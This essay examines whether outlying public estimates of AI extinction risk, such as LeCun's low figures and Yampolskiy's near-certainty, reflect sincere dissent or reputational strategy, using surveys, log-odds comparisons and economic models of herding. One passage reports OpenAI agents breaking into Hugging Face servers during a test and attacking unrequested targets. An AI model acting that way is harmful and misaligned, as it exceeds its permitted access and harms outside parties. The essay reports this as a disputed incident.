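# Contrarian Positions on AI Extinction Risk: Sincere Dissent or Reputational Differentiation?

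## What does it mean to be a contrarian on AI extinction risk?

AI extinction risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence (AI) kills every human, either because people lose control of a very capable system or because someone uses one as a weapon. The worry is about as old as the field. Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that AI would eventually take control from humans, and less than a decade later the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people would be unable to stop intelligent machines from pursuing their own objectives, according to ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). A contrarian on AI extinction risk is an expert whose public view differs greatly from those of most comparable experts. Such a view attracts attention, which can benefit the expert, so listeners may wonder whether the expert believes it, profits from it, or both.

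The disagreement became very public in the autumn of 2026. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, called on the AI industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development and could outrun people's ability to control it. Within nine hours, the four biggest AI laboratories had endorsed a slower pace, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. In a post covered by Scribner (2026) in *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most*, Altman, who runs OpenAI, named humans losing control of AI as one of two ways that progress "could go very badly". However, Yann LeCun, one of the most decorated researchers in the field, told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he was not worried "at all"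 about AI wiping out humanity.

LeCun also complained that Amodei and Altman go around saying "AI can kill us all", a paraphrase blunter than what the two men published that autumn. Amodei's essay warns of lost control and catastrophic damage. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman asked for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. It was researchers who said outright that AI could kill everyone, among them Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, and Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want). *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) printed both men's posts. How far LeCun's view is from that of "the labs" therefore depends somewhat on whose statement it is compared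 with.

LeCun is a French computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's closest equivalent to a Nobel Prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning, the neural-network technology behind today's AI. He was chief AI scientist at Meta and then founded his own company, AMI Labs. Elon Musk, by contrast, has warned for years that AI might end humanity. He runs Tesla and SpaceX, and his engineers build the Grok models. According to 赵's *马斯克最新访谈*, a Chinese account of an interview Musk gave to *The Economist*, the interviewer asked whether he would board a rocket with a 10% to 20% chance of exploding and killing him. Musk said he would, and that he could not stop AI even if he wanted to.

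People in the field use "p(doom)" to mean a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* notes that nobody has a scientific way to calculate this number, and quotes Hinton as saying that anyone who offers one is "really just making a wild guess".

Whether LeCun or Musk is a contrarian depends on the comparison group. The peer range is the span that contains most of a named group's estimates at a given date, and an outlier is a person whose estimate lies well outside it. LeCun is the only one of the three Turing laureates who is not deeply concerned, but he has allies elsewhere. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, put the chance of an AI doomsday at 0%, as Hong (2026) reported in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*. The machine-learning pioneer Michael I. Jordan told Cerf (2026), in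 *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that superintelligence is a science-fiction term. Musk stood with Amodei and Altman in September.

Whether someone is a contrarian depends on the date as much as the group, so a person can become one, or stop being one, without changing their position. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* asks the world, in a single sentence, to treat extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It came with an explanation that people can find it difficult to voice such concerns. By October 2026, Cerf was describing alarm as the dominant discourse and Jordan as the one dissenting from it.

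### Two economists and a growth forecast

Economists have long studied this kind of situation, mostly in fields other than extinction risk. Suppose two economists forecast next year's economic growth. The first, whom everyone respects, publishes 2%. The second would have agreed, but she has freight and payroll figures that nobody else has seen, and those figures alone suggest 3%. Her prior, the view she holds before considering her own evidence, is 2%. The freight and payroll figures are her private signal, which means information, or a reading of the evidence, that one expert has and others lack. If she trusts her prior and her private signal equally, her honest forecast is 2.5%.

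She may not publish 2.5%. If she fears looking foolish, she might publish 2.1%, so that if she is wrong, others will be wrong too. This is herding, which means moving a statement towards what others say by more than the evidence justifies. If she wants clients to notice her, she might publish 3.5%, so that if growth comes in at 3.4%, she will get credit for predicting it. This is anti-herding, which means moving a statement away from what others say by more than the evidence justifies. Her honest 2.5% is neither, although it differs from the first economist's number and is closer to his than the 3% in her own figures, because the evidence justifies both the difference and the move towards him.

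A client who sees only the published 3.5% cannot tell whether the economist exaggerated. That number might come from an economist who really thinks 2.5% and added a point for effect. But an honest economist whose private figures pointed to 5% would also have published 3.5%, since that is halfway between 2% and 5%.

The client can wait for the statistics office to publish the growth figure, and over some years an economist who habitually exaggerates will be seen to miss often. This is feedback, the audience's later discovery of whether a prediction was right. It disciplines forecasters less if the client hires only whoever came closest, because the two economists are then in a forecasting contest, which rewards beating rivals rather than accuracy itself. A forecaster of extinction gets hardly any feedback. If someone gives humanity a 10% chance of dying out this century, its survival is only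 weak evidence against them, because they thought survival was 90% likely, and after an extinction nobody would be left to check the forecast.

Herding is hard to show, but Coxon alleged it of his former colleagues. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while telling him privately that they are afraid. This is one man's account of private conversations. If he is right, though, the range of peers' public estimates is lower than the range of their actual beliefs, and someone who warns loudly is less of an outlier than he appears. People can also drift towards a number without wanting to fit in, through what psychologists call anchoring, in which a figure they have already heard influences their later estimates.

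### Why small probabilities need their own scale

Subtraction works for comparing growth forecasts, which differ by a point or two, but it is misleading for probabilities of catastrophe, which range from tiny fractions of a percent to near certainty. Moving from 0.01% to 1% and moving from 10% to 11% are both changes of about one percentage point, yet the first makes the estimate a hundred times larger and the second raises it by only a tenth.

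Log-odds deal with this. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 10% is about −2.2, 1% is about −4.6 and 0.01% is about −9.2. On this scale, going from 0.01% to 1% is a change of 4.6 units, while going from 10% to 11% is a change of about 0.1.

The log-odds scale also shows how people can disagree even when they interpret evidence the same way. Suppose two researchers agree that an AI accident was ten times as likely to happen in a world headed for catastrophe as in a safe one. That evidence adds ln 10, or about 2.3, to each person's log-odds. The researcher whose prior was 1% now says roughly 9%, and the one whose prior was 0.01% now says 0.1%. The gap between them has grown from about 1 percentage point to about 9, which a journalist would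 report as a widening rift, but it is unchanged in log-odds because they disagreed only in their priors. Huang's figure of 0%, taken literally, has log-odds of minus infinity, so no accident, however bad, could change it. He presumably meant "too small to think about", which suggests that much of this vocabulary is rhetoric.

### What could lie behind an outlying statement

Dissent is sincere when the speaker believes what they say, whatever they gain by saying it. It is strategic when the speaker misstates their belief to gain something. A statement can be an outlier for several reasons, and about half of them are innocent.

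People may disagree about the risk because they have different information. Employees of the laboratories work with models that the public has not seen, which is why VandeHei and Allen thought it reckless to ignore their fears. People may also interpret the same information differently. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, programs that act on their own towards a goal, broke into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face during a test. LeCun says the agents did exactly what OpenAI had asked of them, in test enclosures that were "leaky and horribly designed". Amodei says a swarm of agents attacked targets nobody had asked it to attack, and that a more capable swarm with the same inclinations could do catastrophic damage. They disagree partly about the facts of the incident, which an investigation can settle, and partly about what people can infer from a small accident about a large one.

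That second dispute stems from different priors. LeCun told an audience in Seoul in October that AI improves gradually and in many fields, so no system with superpowers could suddenly appear and dominate humanity, as 박 (2026) reported in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. Anyone who starts from that view will find most incidents unalarming, which is consistent with their prior.

People also mean different things by "doom", so two people who agreed about every future event could still quote very different probabilities of it. As Axios points out, some speakers mean literal extinction, and others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. Musk, for example, said in the *Economist* interview that humans were unlikely to still be in charge in ten years, but that the most probable result was great benefit for everyone. If doom means lost control, his p(doom) must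 be above one half, but he did not dispute the interviewer's figure of 10% to 20% for everyone dying.

The remaining explanations involve some gain to the speaker. One is the wish to look talented or independent. Jordan suspects a similar motive in the young employees who resign from AI companies with a public warning. He said they know they will attract attention, and that it lets others see them as important figures. One could suspect the same of a celebrated professor who tells a newspaper that the whole industry is hysterical.

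The wish for attention is a cruder motive, since it does not require anyone to think well of the speaker. Amodei (2026) complained in *The Adolescence of Technology* that when worry about AI peaked in 2023 and 2024, some of the "least sensible voices rose to the top", often through sensational social media accounts. That can happen even if nobody exaggerates. If a thousand people say what they sincerely think and the public passes on only the ten most startling views, the debate will look full of extremists.

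Participants most often accuse one another of having commercial or political motives. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, called Amodei's proposals for regulation "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford to follow but startups cannot, as VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. Huang said the people who spread doomsday narratives must have "ulterior reasons", but he sells the chips AI runs on, so he has his own reason to want the public calm. LeCun's company builds world models for industry, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*. These systems are meant to predict how surroundings will change, and he argues that today's language models lack that kind of understanding. Politicians have a similar stake, because alarming or reassuring people can help them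 pass or block a law.

More than one of these explanations can be true, and showing that someone gains from a belief does not refute it. Amodei writes openly that Anthropic set out to show that a company could build carefully and also succeed commercially, so he arranged to profit from his belief. The financial interest may also have come after the belief. A scientist who thinks that language models are a dead end will naturally found a company that builds something else, and from then on he has a financial reason to hold that opinion. Sometimes the costs are visible too. Altman told Shontell (2026), in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*, that OpenAI's stock-market listing was "ill-timed" given the safety concerns and would not happen until 2027. Such a delay is weak evidence of sincerity, though stronger than another speech would be.

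### Gaining from the difference, or from what people do

Reputational differentiation means disagreeing in order to be seen as more talented or more independent than one's peers. People often group it with commercial interest because both can be ways to make money. The economist who publishes a figure of 3.5% to win clients is after money, and so is the laboratory that wants a law its small competitors cannot afford to obey. But the economist benefits from the disagreement itself, while the laboratory benefits only if its statement persuades someone else to act, in this case a legislature.

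We can tell the two apart by imagining that everyone else starts saying the same thing. The economist would lose her advantage, since a forecast of 3.5% does nothing for her reputation once the whole profession has published it. The laboratory would keep its advantage and probably gain more, because legislators are more likely to act on a warning that every company repeats. Sacks's charge against the laboratories, whether or not it is true, is therefore not a charge of anti-herding, since four rivals that endorse the same slowdown within nine hours are not trying to stand out from one another.

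The test separates two suspicions about LeCun that his critics might easily confuse. He could gain a reputation as the only one of the three laureates who didn't panic, which he would lose if Hinton and Bengio came to agree with him. Or he could gain commercially if investors moved their money from language models to the kind of system he sells, in which case he would welcome the other two as allies. For Musk, the corresponding gains would be a reputation for having seen the danger early and the commercial benefit of rules that slow his competitors.

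Commercial interest and the wish to stand out also influence statements differently. A commercial interest favours the same side of the question whatever other people think. A chip seller, for example, benefits from public calm, so it has a reason to play down the risk whether most people are alarmed or indifferent. Someone who wants to stand out has a reason to disagree with the majority, whichever side it takes, and so would play down the risk when most people are frightened and stress it when most are relaxed.

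## Whose estimates actually lie outside the range of their peers?

Wikipedia and the campaign group PauseAI keep lists of well-known people's p(doom), and journalists and academics copy from them. The lists put answers to different questions in one column, and some of the numbers are hard to trace to anything the person said.

LeCun's estimate is one of the hardest to pin down. TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity* (2024) put it below 0.01%, or less likely than an asteroid wiping us out, but did not identify when or where he said so. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of AI dangers, repeats the number and lists Wikipedia and PauseAI among its sources. Axios quoted LeCun in September 2026 without a number. He said that every guess was wild, but that doom was "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

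At the Abundance Summit in 2024, Musk said there was some chance that AI would end humanity, and that he probably agreed with Hinton that the chance was "about 10% or 20% or something like that", according to TechRadar. Musk took his number from Hinton, so the two shouldn't count as independent estimates.

Hinton's figure varies by source. The same article gave it as 10% within 20 years. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gives 10% to 20% for extinction, the range usually reported, while *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) gives 50%, citing Wikipedia's list.

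Amodei's and Bengio's estimates cover more than extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Amodei's 10% to 25% as the chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", and Bengio's 20%, from 2023, as the chance that AI "turns out catastrophic". In 2025 Amodei told Axios there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Either man could think extinction is much less likely. Altman's best-known warning, that superintelligence is probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, includes no number.

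The two remaining estimates are very far apart. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who works on AI safety, at 99.9%, while Axios lists him at 99.99% and TechRadar at 99.999999%. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave his own estimate in a post on X that VandeHei and Allen reprinted, writing that he thought it more than 10% likely that AI would kill all humans within the next decade.

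The table marks statements from before 2025 as history, because AI has changed so much since then that the speakers might answer differently today.

| Speaker | Date | Stated chance | Outcome | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | by 2024 (history) | below 0.01% | AI wipes out humanity | below −9.2 |
| Yann LeCun | September 2026 | no number | "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | – |
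| Elon Musk | 2024 (history) | 10% or 20% | AI ends humanity | −2.2 to −1.4 |
| Geoffrey Hinton | by 2024 (history), still current in the press in 2026 | 10% to 20% | human extinction | −2.2 to −1.4 |
| Yoshua Bengio | 2023 (history) | 20% | AI "turns out catastrophic" | −1.4 |
| Dario Amodei | by 2025 | 10% to 25% | catastrophe on the scale of civilisation | −2.2 to −1.1 |
| Dario Amodei | 2025 | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | −1.1 |
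| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | above 10% | all humans killed within ten years | above −2.2 |
| Roman Yampolskiy | as quoted in 2026 | 99.99% | existential catastrophe | +9.2 |

Measured in log-odds, LeCun and Yampolskiy are both far outside the range of their peers. Amodei's range of 10% to 25% is only 1.1 units wide, and it contains the usual figures for Musk, Hinton and Bengio. LeCun's 0.01% is 7 units below the bottom of that range, so his odds are about 1,100 times smaller than Amodei's lowest. Yampolskiy is about 10 units above the top. In percentage points, LeCun looks like a moderate, because his estimate is only 10 points below a range that is 15 points wide.

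Both distances are less exact than they look, and the two figures furthest from the rest also have the weakest sourcing. Moving Yampolskiy's estimate from 99.99% to 99.999999% adds another 9.2 units, the same distance as between LeCun's figure and 50%, and it's hard to imagine what evidence could justify the extra nines. He presumably means that doom is practically certain.

### What researchers say when someone asks all of them

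Famous people are a poor sample of the field, so a survey gives a better idea of the peer range. The most useful one is from autumn 2023, so it too is dated. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at six leading AI venues. Different respondents received different wordings of the question about extinction. Depending on the wording, between 37.8% and 51.4% put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more.

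Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, has since published the spread of answers to one version of the question, which asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" with no deadline. The 1,321 researchers who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

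That range includes LeCun. If its lower end is 0%, then at least about one researcher in twenty put the risk at or near zero. LeCun is therefore at the low edge of his profession as it stood in 2023, but not outside it. Musk, Hinton and Amodei are above the median and close to the mean, while Yampolskiy is outside the range.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticized this survey and linked it to effective altruism, a movement that increasingly treats AI as a threat on a par with nuclear weapons. Only 15% of those invited responded, and people who already feared extinction may have been more likely to do so. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, replies in its *FAQ* that the invitation did not mention risk, and that respondents who had thought little or very little about the subject gave the same median of 5%. That is a good answer to the charge that worried researchers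 inflated the median, but it doesn't show that people who have hardly considered a question have a reliable opinion about it.

This result is compatible with a newer and larger survey in which few researchers mentioned existential risk. Researchers at University College London collected answers from 4,260 AI researchers in the summer of 2024, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025). Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3% brought up existential risk when asked an open question about what worried them most, though a larger group worried about controlling or aligning future systems. Someone can think there is a 5% chance of extinction and still name misinformation as their main worry. The London survey also had a response rate of only 4%, according to AI Impacts.

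Both surveys predate the advances of 2025 and 2026. AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2024 and described the results as "coming soon".

### What forecasters say

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which answers new questions every few months, provides more recent estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the round of May and June 2026. The institute asked how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe by 2100 in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The median expert puts the chance at 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10% if by then it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work.

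A catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity is much milder than extinction, so the same experts would presumably give extinction a lower probability. Musk's and Hinton's estimates of 10% to 20% are therefore somewhat high by this panel's standards, even in the rapid-progress scenario.

The same institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, so its results are also dated. It brought together experts on various risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics over a few months or years. They exchanged arguments in teams over four stages. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that the median AI expert put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, a gap of about 2 units in log-odds. Extinction here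 included any fall in the population below 5,000. For a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity, the medians were 12% and 2.13%.

The superforecasters' estimates could be right because they are better at forecasting, or wrong because they know less about AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later checked 38 of the tournament's near-term questions and found the two groups about equally accurate, so their record gives no strong reason to prefer either group's estimate. The fifth of participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts tended to give lower risks, but only five of them were AI experts, and the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting one another.

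The next table shows the distance, in log-odds, between each group's median estimate and the estimates of three of the individuals. The groups answered somewhat different questions, so only the large differences mean much.

| Comparison group | Median | LeCun (0.01%) | Musk (10% to 20%) | Yampolskiy (99.99%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 (history) | 5% | 6.3 below | 0.7 to 1.6 above | 12.2 above |
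| Expert panel, 2026, slow progress | 2% | 5.3 below | 1.7 to 2.5 above | 13.1 above |
| Expert panel, 2026, rapid progress | 10% | 7.0 below | 0 to 0.8 above | 11.4 above |
| Tournament's AI experts, 2022 (history) | 3% | 5.7 below | 1.3 to 2.1 above | 12.7 above |
| Tournament's superforecasters, 2022 (history) | 0.38% | 3.6 below | 3.4 to 4.2 above | 14.8 above |

Yampolskiy's estimate is an outlier in every row. Musk's is close to the median of every expert group, and LeCun's is far from all of them. But the superforecasters are about halfway between Musk and LeCun, so anyone who trusts trained forecasters more than AI specialists should find Musk's high estimate and LeCun's low one about equally unusual.

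Whether LeCun is an outlier also depends on the deadline, which his estimate doesn't specify, and on whether 0.01% is still his view. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2050 was 0.03%, only about three times his figure, so if he was thinking of the next few decades, he was fairly close to them. They also put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 4%. If LeCun thinks of nuclear war in roughly those terms, "a lot less likely" could mean 0.4%, which is about what the median superforecaster gave for extinction from AI, or it could mean 0.0001%. The phrase is therefore compatible with an ordinary sceptical forecast, unlike the 0.01% in the lists.

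No survey covers two other relevant comparison groups well. The first is executives who build the leading language models. Amodei and Musk give similar numbers and Altman warns of the risk without giving a number, so LeCun, who now runs a company too, is the outlier. He is not alone if the group includes people who sell to those laboratories, since Huang of Nvidia says 0%. The second group is people who have made their careers in AI safety, among whom high numbers are common. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's earliest writers, at more than 95%, and the researcher Dan Hendrycks at more than 80%. "More than 95%" might mean 96% or 99.99%, so Yudkowsky's estimate may be close to Yampolskiy's.

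### When Musk stood apart

Musk began warning about AI in 2014, when the subject had little standing. Müller and Bostrom polled experts in 2012 and 2013 because, as they explained in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), some people worried about superintelligence while others ignored it or considered it science fiction. In 2017 Musk called AI "a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization". Few other heads of large companies were talking like that, though in 2015 Altman had already published his remark about the greatest threat.

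Musk gave no probability in those years that could go in the table, but AI Impacts surveyed researchers in 2016. Their median probability of an extremely bad outcome was about 5%, the same as in 2023. Most people would find that alarming, but very few researchers said anything similar in public. Musk's position in 2016 was therefore much further from what his peers said publicly than from what they thought.

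Others began warning of extinction in 2023. Hinton, a Turing laureate who had believed that general AI was decades away, left Google that May to speak freely, and hundreds of prominent people signed the one-sentence statement on extinction. When Musk gave a figure in 2024, he could borrow Hinton's. Musk's own warnings had stayed steady, for whatever reason, and mostly the others had changed their positions.

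### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

Something similar happened much faster in September 2026. Coxon had spent three years researching how to train AI models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. On 8 September he announced on X that he was leaving and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that OpenAI's staff had not taken in what was at stake, while Anthropic's understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

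People had left AI companies with such warnings before, but this time, unusually, colleagues who were staying agreed with Coxon. Hubinger replied with his estimate of more than 10% and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another of its safety teams, wrote that more senior employees are more concerned. A third safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

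Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compared this with 6.1 million for Jan Leike's very similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024, and about 1 million for Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026. Within about two days, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and Bernie Sanders, on the left, was working on a bill to pause AI development. Lichtenberg thinks timing explains much of the reaction, because the public was already angry with the industry for other reasons. By September, polls found that at least 71% of Americans opposed a data centre in their area. He also warns that repetition can spread a claim whether or not it is true, and can make agreement look wider than it is.

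Nolan pointed out that the typical researcher in the 2022 survey had already put the chance of extinction or something similar through loss of control at 10%, the same figure Hubinger gave. But Hubinger's claim is bolder, because he meant that everyone would be dead within ten years. The tournament's AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2050 at 1.1%. The 2026 panel, assuming rapid progress, put the chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2050 at only 5%. Hubinger's estimate is well above both, though it may still be typical of Anthropic's safety staff if Marks's impression of his colleagues is right.

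Some readers objected to his giving a number at all. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, the software engineer Gold (2026) argued that the public takes 10% from an "alignment science lead" as an expert estimate, although nobody has ever observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. This is a good reason to doubt that 10% is accurate, but it matters less for identifying outliers, which requires only that the numbers reflect how worried people are.

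The range of things a respectable person could say about AI risk changed that month. The news site GDN Online described the debate as moving from whether AI poses a risk to how big the risk is. The day after Coxon's post, Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who once led OpenAI's alignment work, joined the company's board. According to Axios, he wrote that he expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without better alignment, and that "most people could die". A few years earlier, writing that might have kept him off a company's board. LeCun had said nothing more extreme than before, but he now disagreed with senators as well as with Hinton and Bengio.

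The new mainstream view is narrower than expert opinion has ever been. In November 2026 Kauk put the researchers' question to 241 language models. The median answer was 10%, and 90% of the answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Kauk thinks the answers probably reflect published polls and other human writing, and warns that they may convey a consensus that doesn't exist among people. LeCun's view will look stranger to someone who asks a chatbot what experts think than it did to the researchers of 2023, at least one in twenty of whom more or less agreed with him.

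## How can a concern for reputation make disagreement pay?

The first economists to write about experts' reputations expected reputational concerns to produce agreement. *How will they fare on “Judgment Day”?* (Oprea, 2016) begins its history of the subject with John Maynard Keynes's 1936 remark that "it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally". Any reputational incentive to disagree has to outweigh this pressure to conform.

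### Why an expert might stay close to the consensus

*The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) models a forecaster who cares only about the market's opinion of her talent. She and the market share a prior about some quantity, such as next year's economic growth, and she also has a private signal. Talented forecasters get signals that tend to fall closer to the truth, but neither she nor the market knows how talented she is. She publishes a forecast, and when the true figure comes out, the market revises its opinion of her talent.

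Her honest forecast is an average of the prior and her signal, each weighted by its precision, a measure of reliability equal to one divided by the variance of its errors. If her signal has precision τ and the prior has precision ν, the honest weight on her signal is τ/(τ + ν). The economist in the earlier growth example trusted her prior of 2% and her private figure of 3% equally, so this weight was one half and her honest forecast was 2.5%.

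Suppose clients expect her to be honest. If she publishes 2.5%, those who know the prior can work out that her signal was 3%, and they will later compare that 3% with the official figure. She herself expects growth of 2.5%, so she expects her signal to look half a point too high. She would rather have clients believe that her signal was 2.5%, so she publishes 2.25%. In general, she applies the honest weight twice, which reduces the weight on her signal to (τ/(τ + ν))². This is herding, although she has no rivals to imitate and is only moving towards the shared prior.

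Clients who understand what the economist is doing will stop taking 2.25% at face value. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that there is then no equilibrium in which she reveals her signal exactly. In an equilibrium, the audience is right about how the expert behaves, and she has no reason to behave differently. She can still credibly tell people which side of the prior her evidence lies on. If the prior and her signal each have a typical error of one percentage point, her clients in the simplest equilibrium hear either "about 2.6%" or "about 1.4%". An economist whose figures pointed to 5% gives the same forecast as one whose figures pointed to 2.1%. The forecasts are no longer biased towards the prior, but they are vague. *Forecasters’ Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sorensen, 2013) cites a report in *The Economist* that some London dustmen had forecast the economy surprisingly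 well, presumably because they had no reputation as forecasters to protect.

The result depends on how clients judge her and on her not knowing her own talent. If clients ignored her evidence and measured only the distance between her forecast and the outcome, she would do best to publish 2.5%. Most models in which disagreement benefits the forecaster change one of these assumptions or add a reward for being the only one who is right.

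### A premium for being the only smart expert

In *Herding and anti-herding*, Effinger and Polborn (2001) model a reward for being the only smart expert. Two experts speak in turn, the second after hearing the first, and neither knows whether she is smart. According to Oprea's summary, smart experts get the same signal, so agreement is a sign of talent and the second expert has a reason to conform. However, an expert is worth most to an employer if she is the only smart one, since nobody else can then do her job. If that premium is large enough, the second expert always contradicts the first, but otherwise she may herd.

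A small example, simpler than their model, shows how much of this effect the premium can produce by itself. Two experts say whether a project will succeed, and success and failure are equally likely beforehand. Each expert has a one-half chance of being smart and doesn't know whether she is. A smart expert's signal is the truth, and the other kind's signal is a coin toss. The first expert reports her signal, and the second then decides what to say. Once the outcome is known, the audience assesses both experts, assuming that each reported her own signal. The second expert's payoff is 1 if she is the only smart one, w if both are smart and 0 if she is not smart, averaged over the cases the audience still considers possible.

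Suppose first that the second expert's signal conflicts with what the first expert said. One of them is wrong, and each is equally likely to be. If the second expert dissents and is wrong, her reputation falls to zero, because smart experts never err. If she is right, the audience knows that the first expert was guessing and gives her a two-thirds chance of being smart, since a smart expert is always right and a guesser is right half the time. Her expected reputation from dissenting is therefore half of 2/3, or 1/3.

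If she agrees instead, half the time both are wrong and she gets nothing, and half the time both are right. Two honest experts would both be right in nine cases out of sixteen. In four of those nine both are smart, and in two only the second is. The audience therefore values her at (4w + 2)/9 when both are right, and her expected payoff from agreeing is half of that, (2w + 1)/9.

Now suppose her signal matches the first expert's statement. The two signals are then correct nine times out of ten, so her expected gain from following is nine-tenths of (4w + 2)/9, or (2w + 1)/5. If she pretends to disagree, she gains only in the one case in ten when both signals are wrong, so her expected gain is a tenth of 2/3, or 1/15.

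| Her signal | What she does | Payoff | If w = 0 | If w = 1/2 | If w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts with the first statement | Agrees | (2w + 1)/9 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| Conflicts with the first statement | Dissents honestly | 1/3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Matches the first statement | Agrees honestly | (2w + 1)/5 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Matches the first statement | Dissents falsely | 1/15 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

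Any premium (w below 1) makes honest dissent better than suppressing a conflicting signal, but no premium makes false dissent worthwhile here. Even if being one of two smart experts is worth nothing, following a matching signal has three times the payoff of pretending to disagree. The second expert in this example therefore dissents whenever she really disagrees, and only then, which is what a client would want.

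Effinger and Polborn's expert goes further and contradicts the first expert whatever her own evidence shows. The example produces the same pattern if the audience has to judge before the truth comes out, because the second expert was kept honest by the later check on whether she was right. Without that check, her payoff depends only on whether the two statements match. It is (2w + 1)/5 if she agrees and 1/3 if she dissents, so she always dissents when w is below 1/3 and always agrees when it is above 1/3.

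That version works only on a gullible audience, though. If she always dissents, her dissent carries no information about her, and people who understood this would stop rewarding it. Constant dissent can survive as a convention if the audience would think even worse of her for agreeing. But dissent raises her standing with people who understand her motives only if talented experts do dissent more often than others.

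### Experts who know how good they are

Talented experts dissent more often, even when everyone is honest, because their private evidence deserves more weight. Suppose half of a country's economists are talented and give their evidence a weight of 0.75, while the others give theirs only 0.25. The prior for growth is 2%, with a typical error of one point. About 25% of the talented economists' honest forecasts will then fall at least a full point from the prior, compared with about 5% of the others'. A client who judges such a forecast before the growth figure appears should think it more than five times as likely to have come from a talented economist as from one of the others.

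An economist who knows that she is less talented therefore has a reason to publish a bolder number than she believes. A talented one may also exaggerate, so that nobody mistakes her for an ordinary forecaster with unremarkable data. *Garbling an evaluation to retain an advantage* (Andina-Díaz and García-Martínez, 2023) surveys this literature and notes that models of herding usually assume experts don't know their own ability, while models of anti-herding usually assume they do. Effinger and Polborn's model is an exception.

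*Anti-herding and strategic consultation* (Levy 2004) models a decision maker who knows her own ability and wants others to think highly of it. She has private information and can also draw on public information, such as the prior or an adviser's recommendation. She contradicts the public information more often than the evidence justifies, because a less able person would rely on it, and she does so even though her audience eventually learns which decision was right. Some of these decision makers refuse to consult anyone, although advice is free. Advisers who care only about the outcome slant their recommendations because they expect the decision maker to overreact against them. An earlier paper, *Strategic Consultation in the Presence of Career Concerns* (2000), reached similar results without any competition for wages or a future job, so an expert can gain from contradicting the accepted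 view even if she has no rival to outdo.

Avery and Chevalier (1999), in *Herding over the career*, show how the same person can switch from herding to anti-herding. In their model, managers make decisions in sequence and want to appear able, and the audience never learns who was right. Managers with no private knowledge of their own ability herd, while those with enough private knowledge anti-herd, which makes their decisions somewhat worse. Ottaviani and Sørensen read the model as implying that, if people learn how good they are as they get older, young managers should be conservative and older ones should exaggerate.

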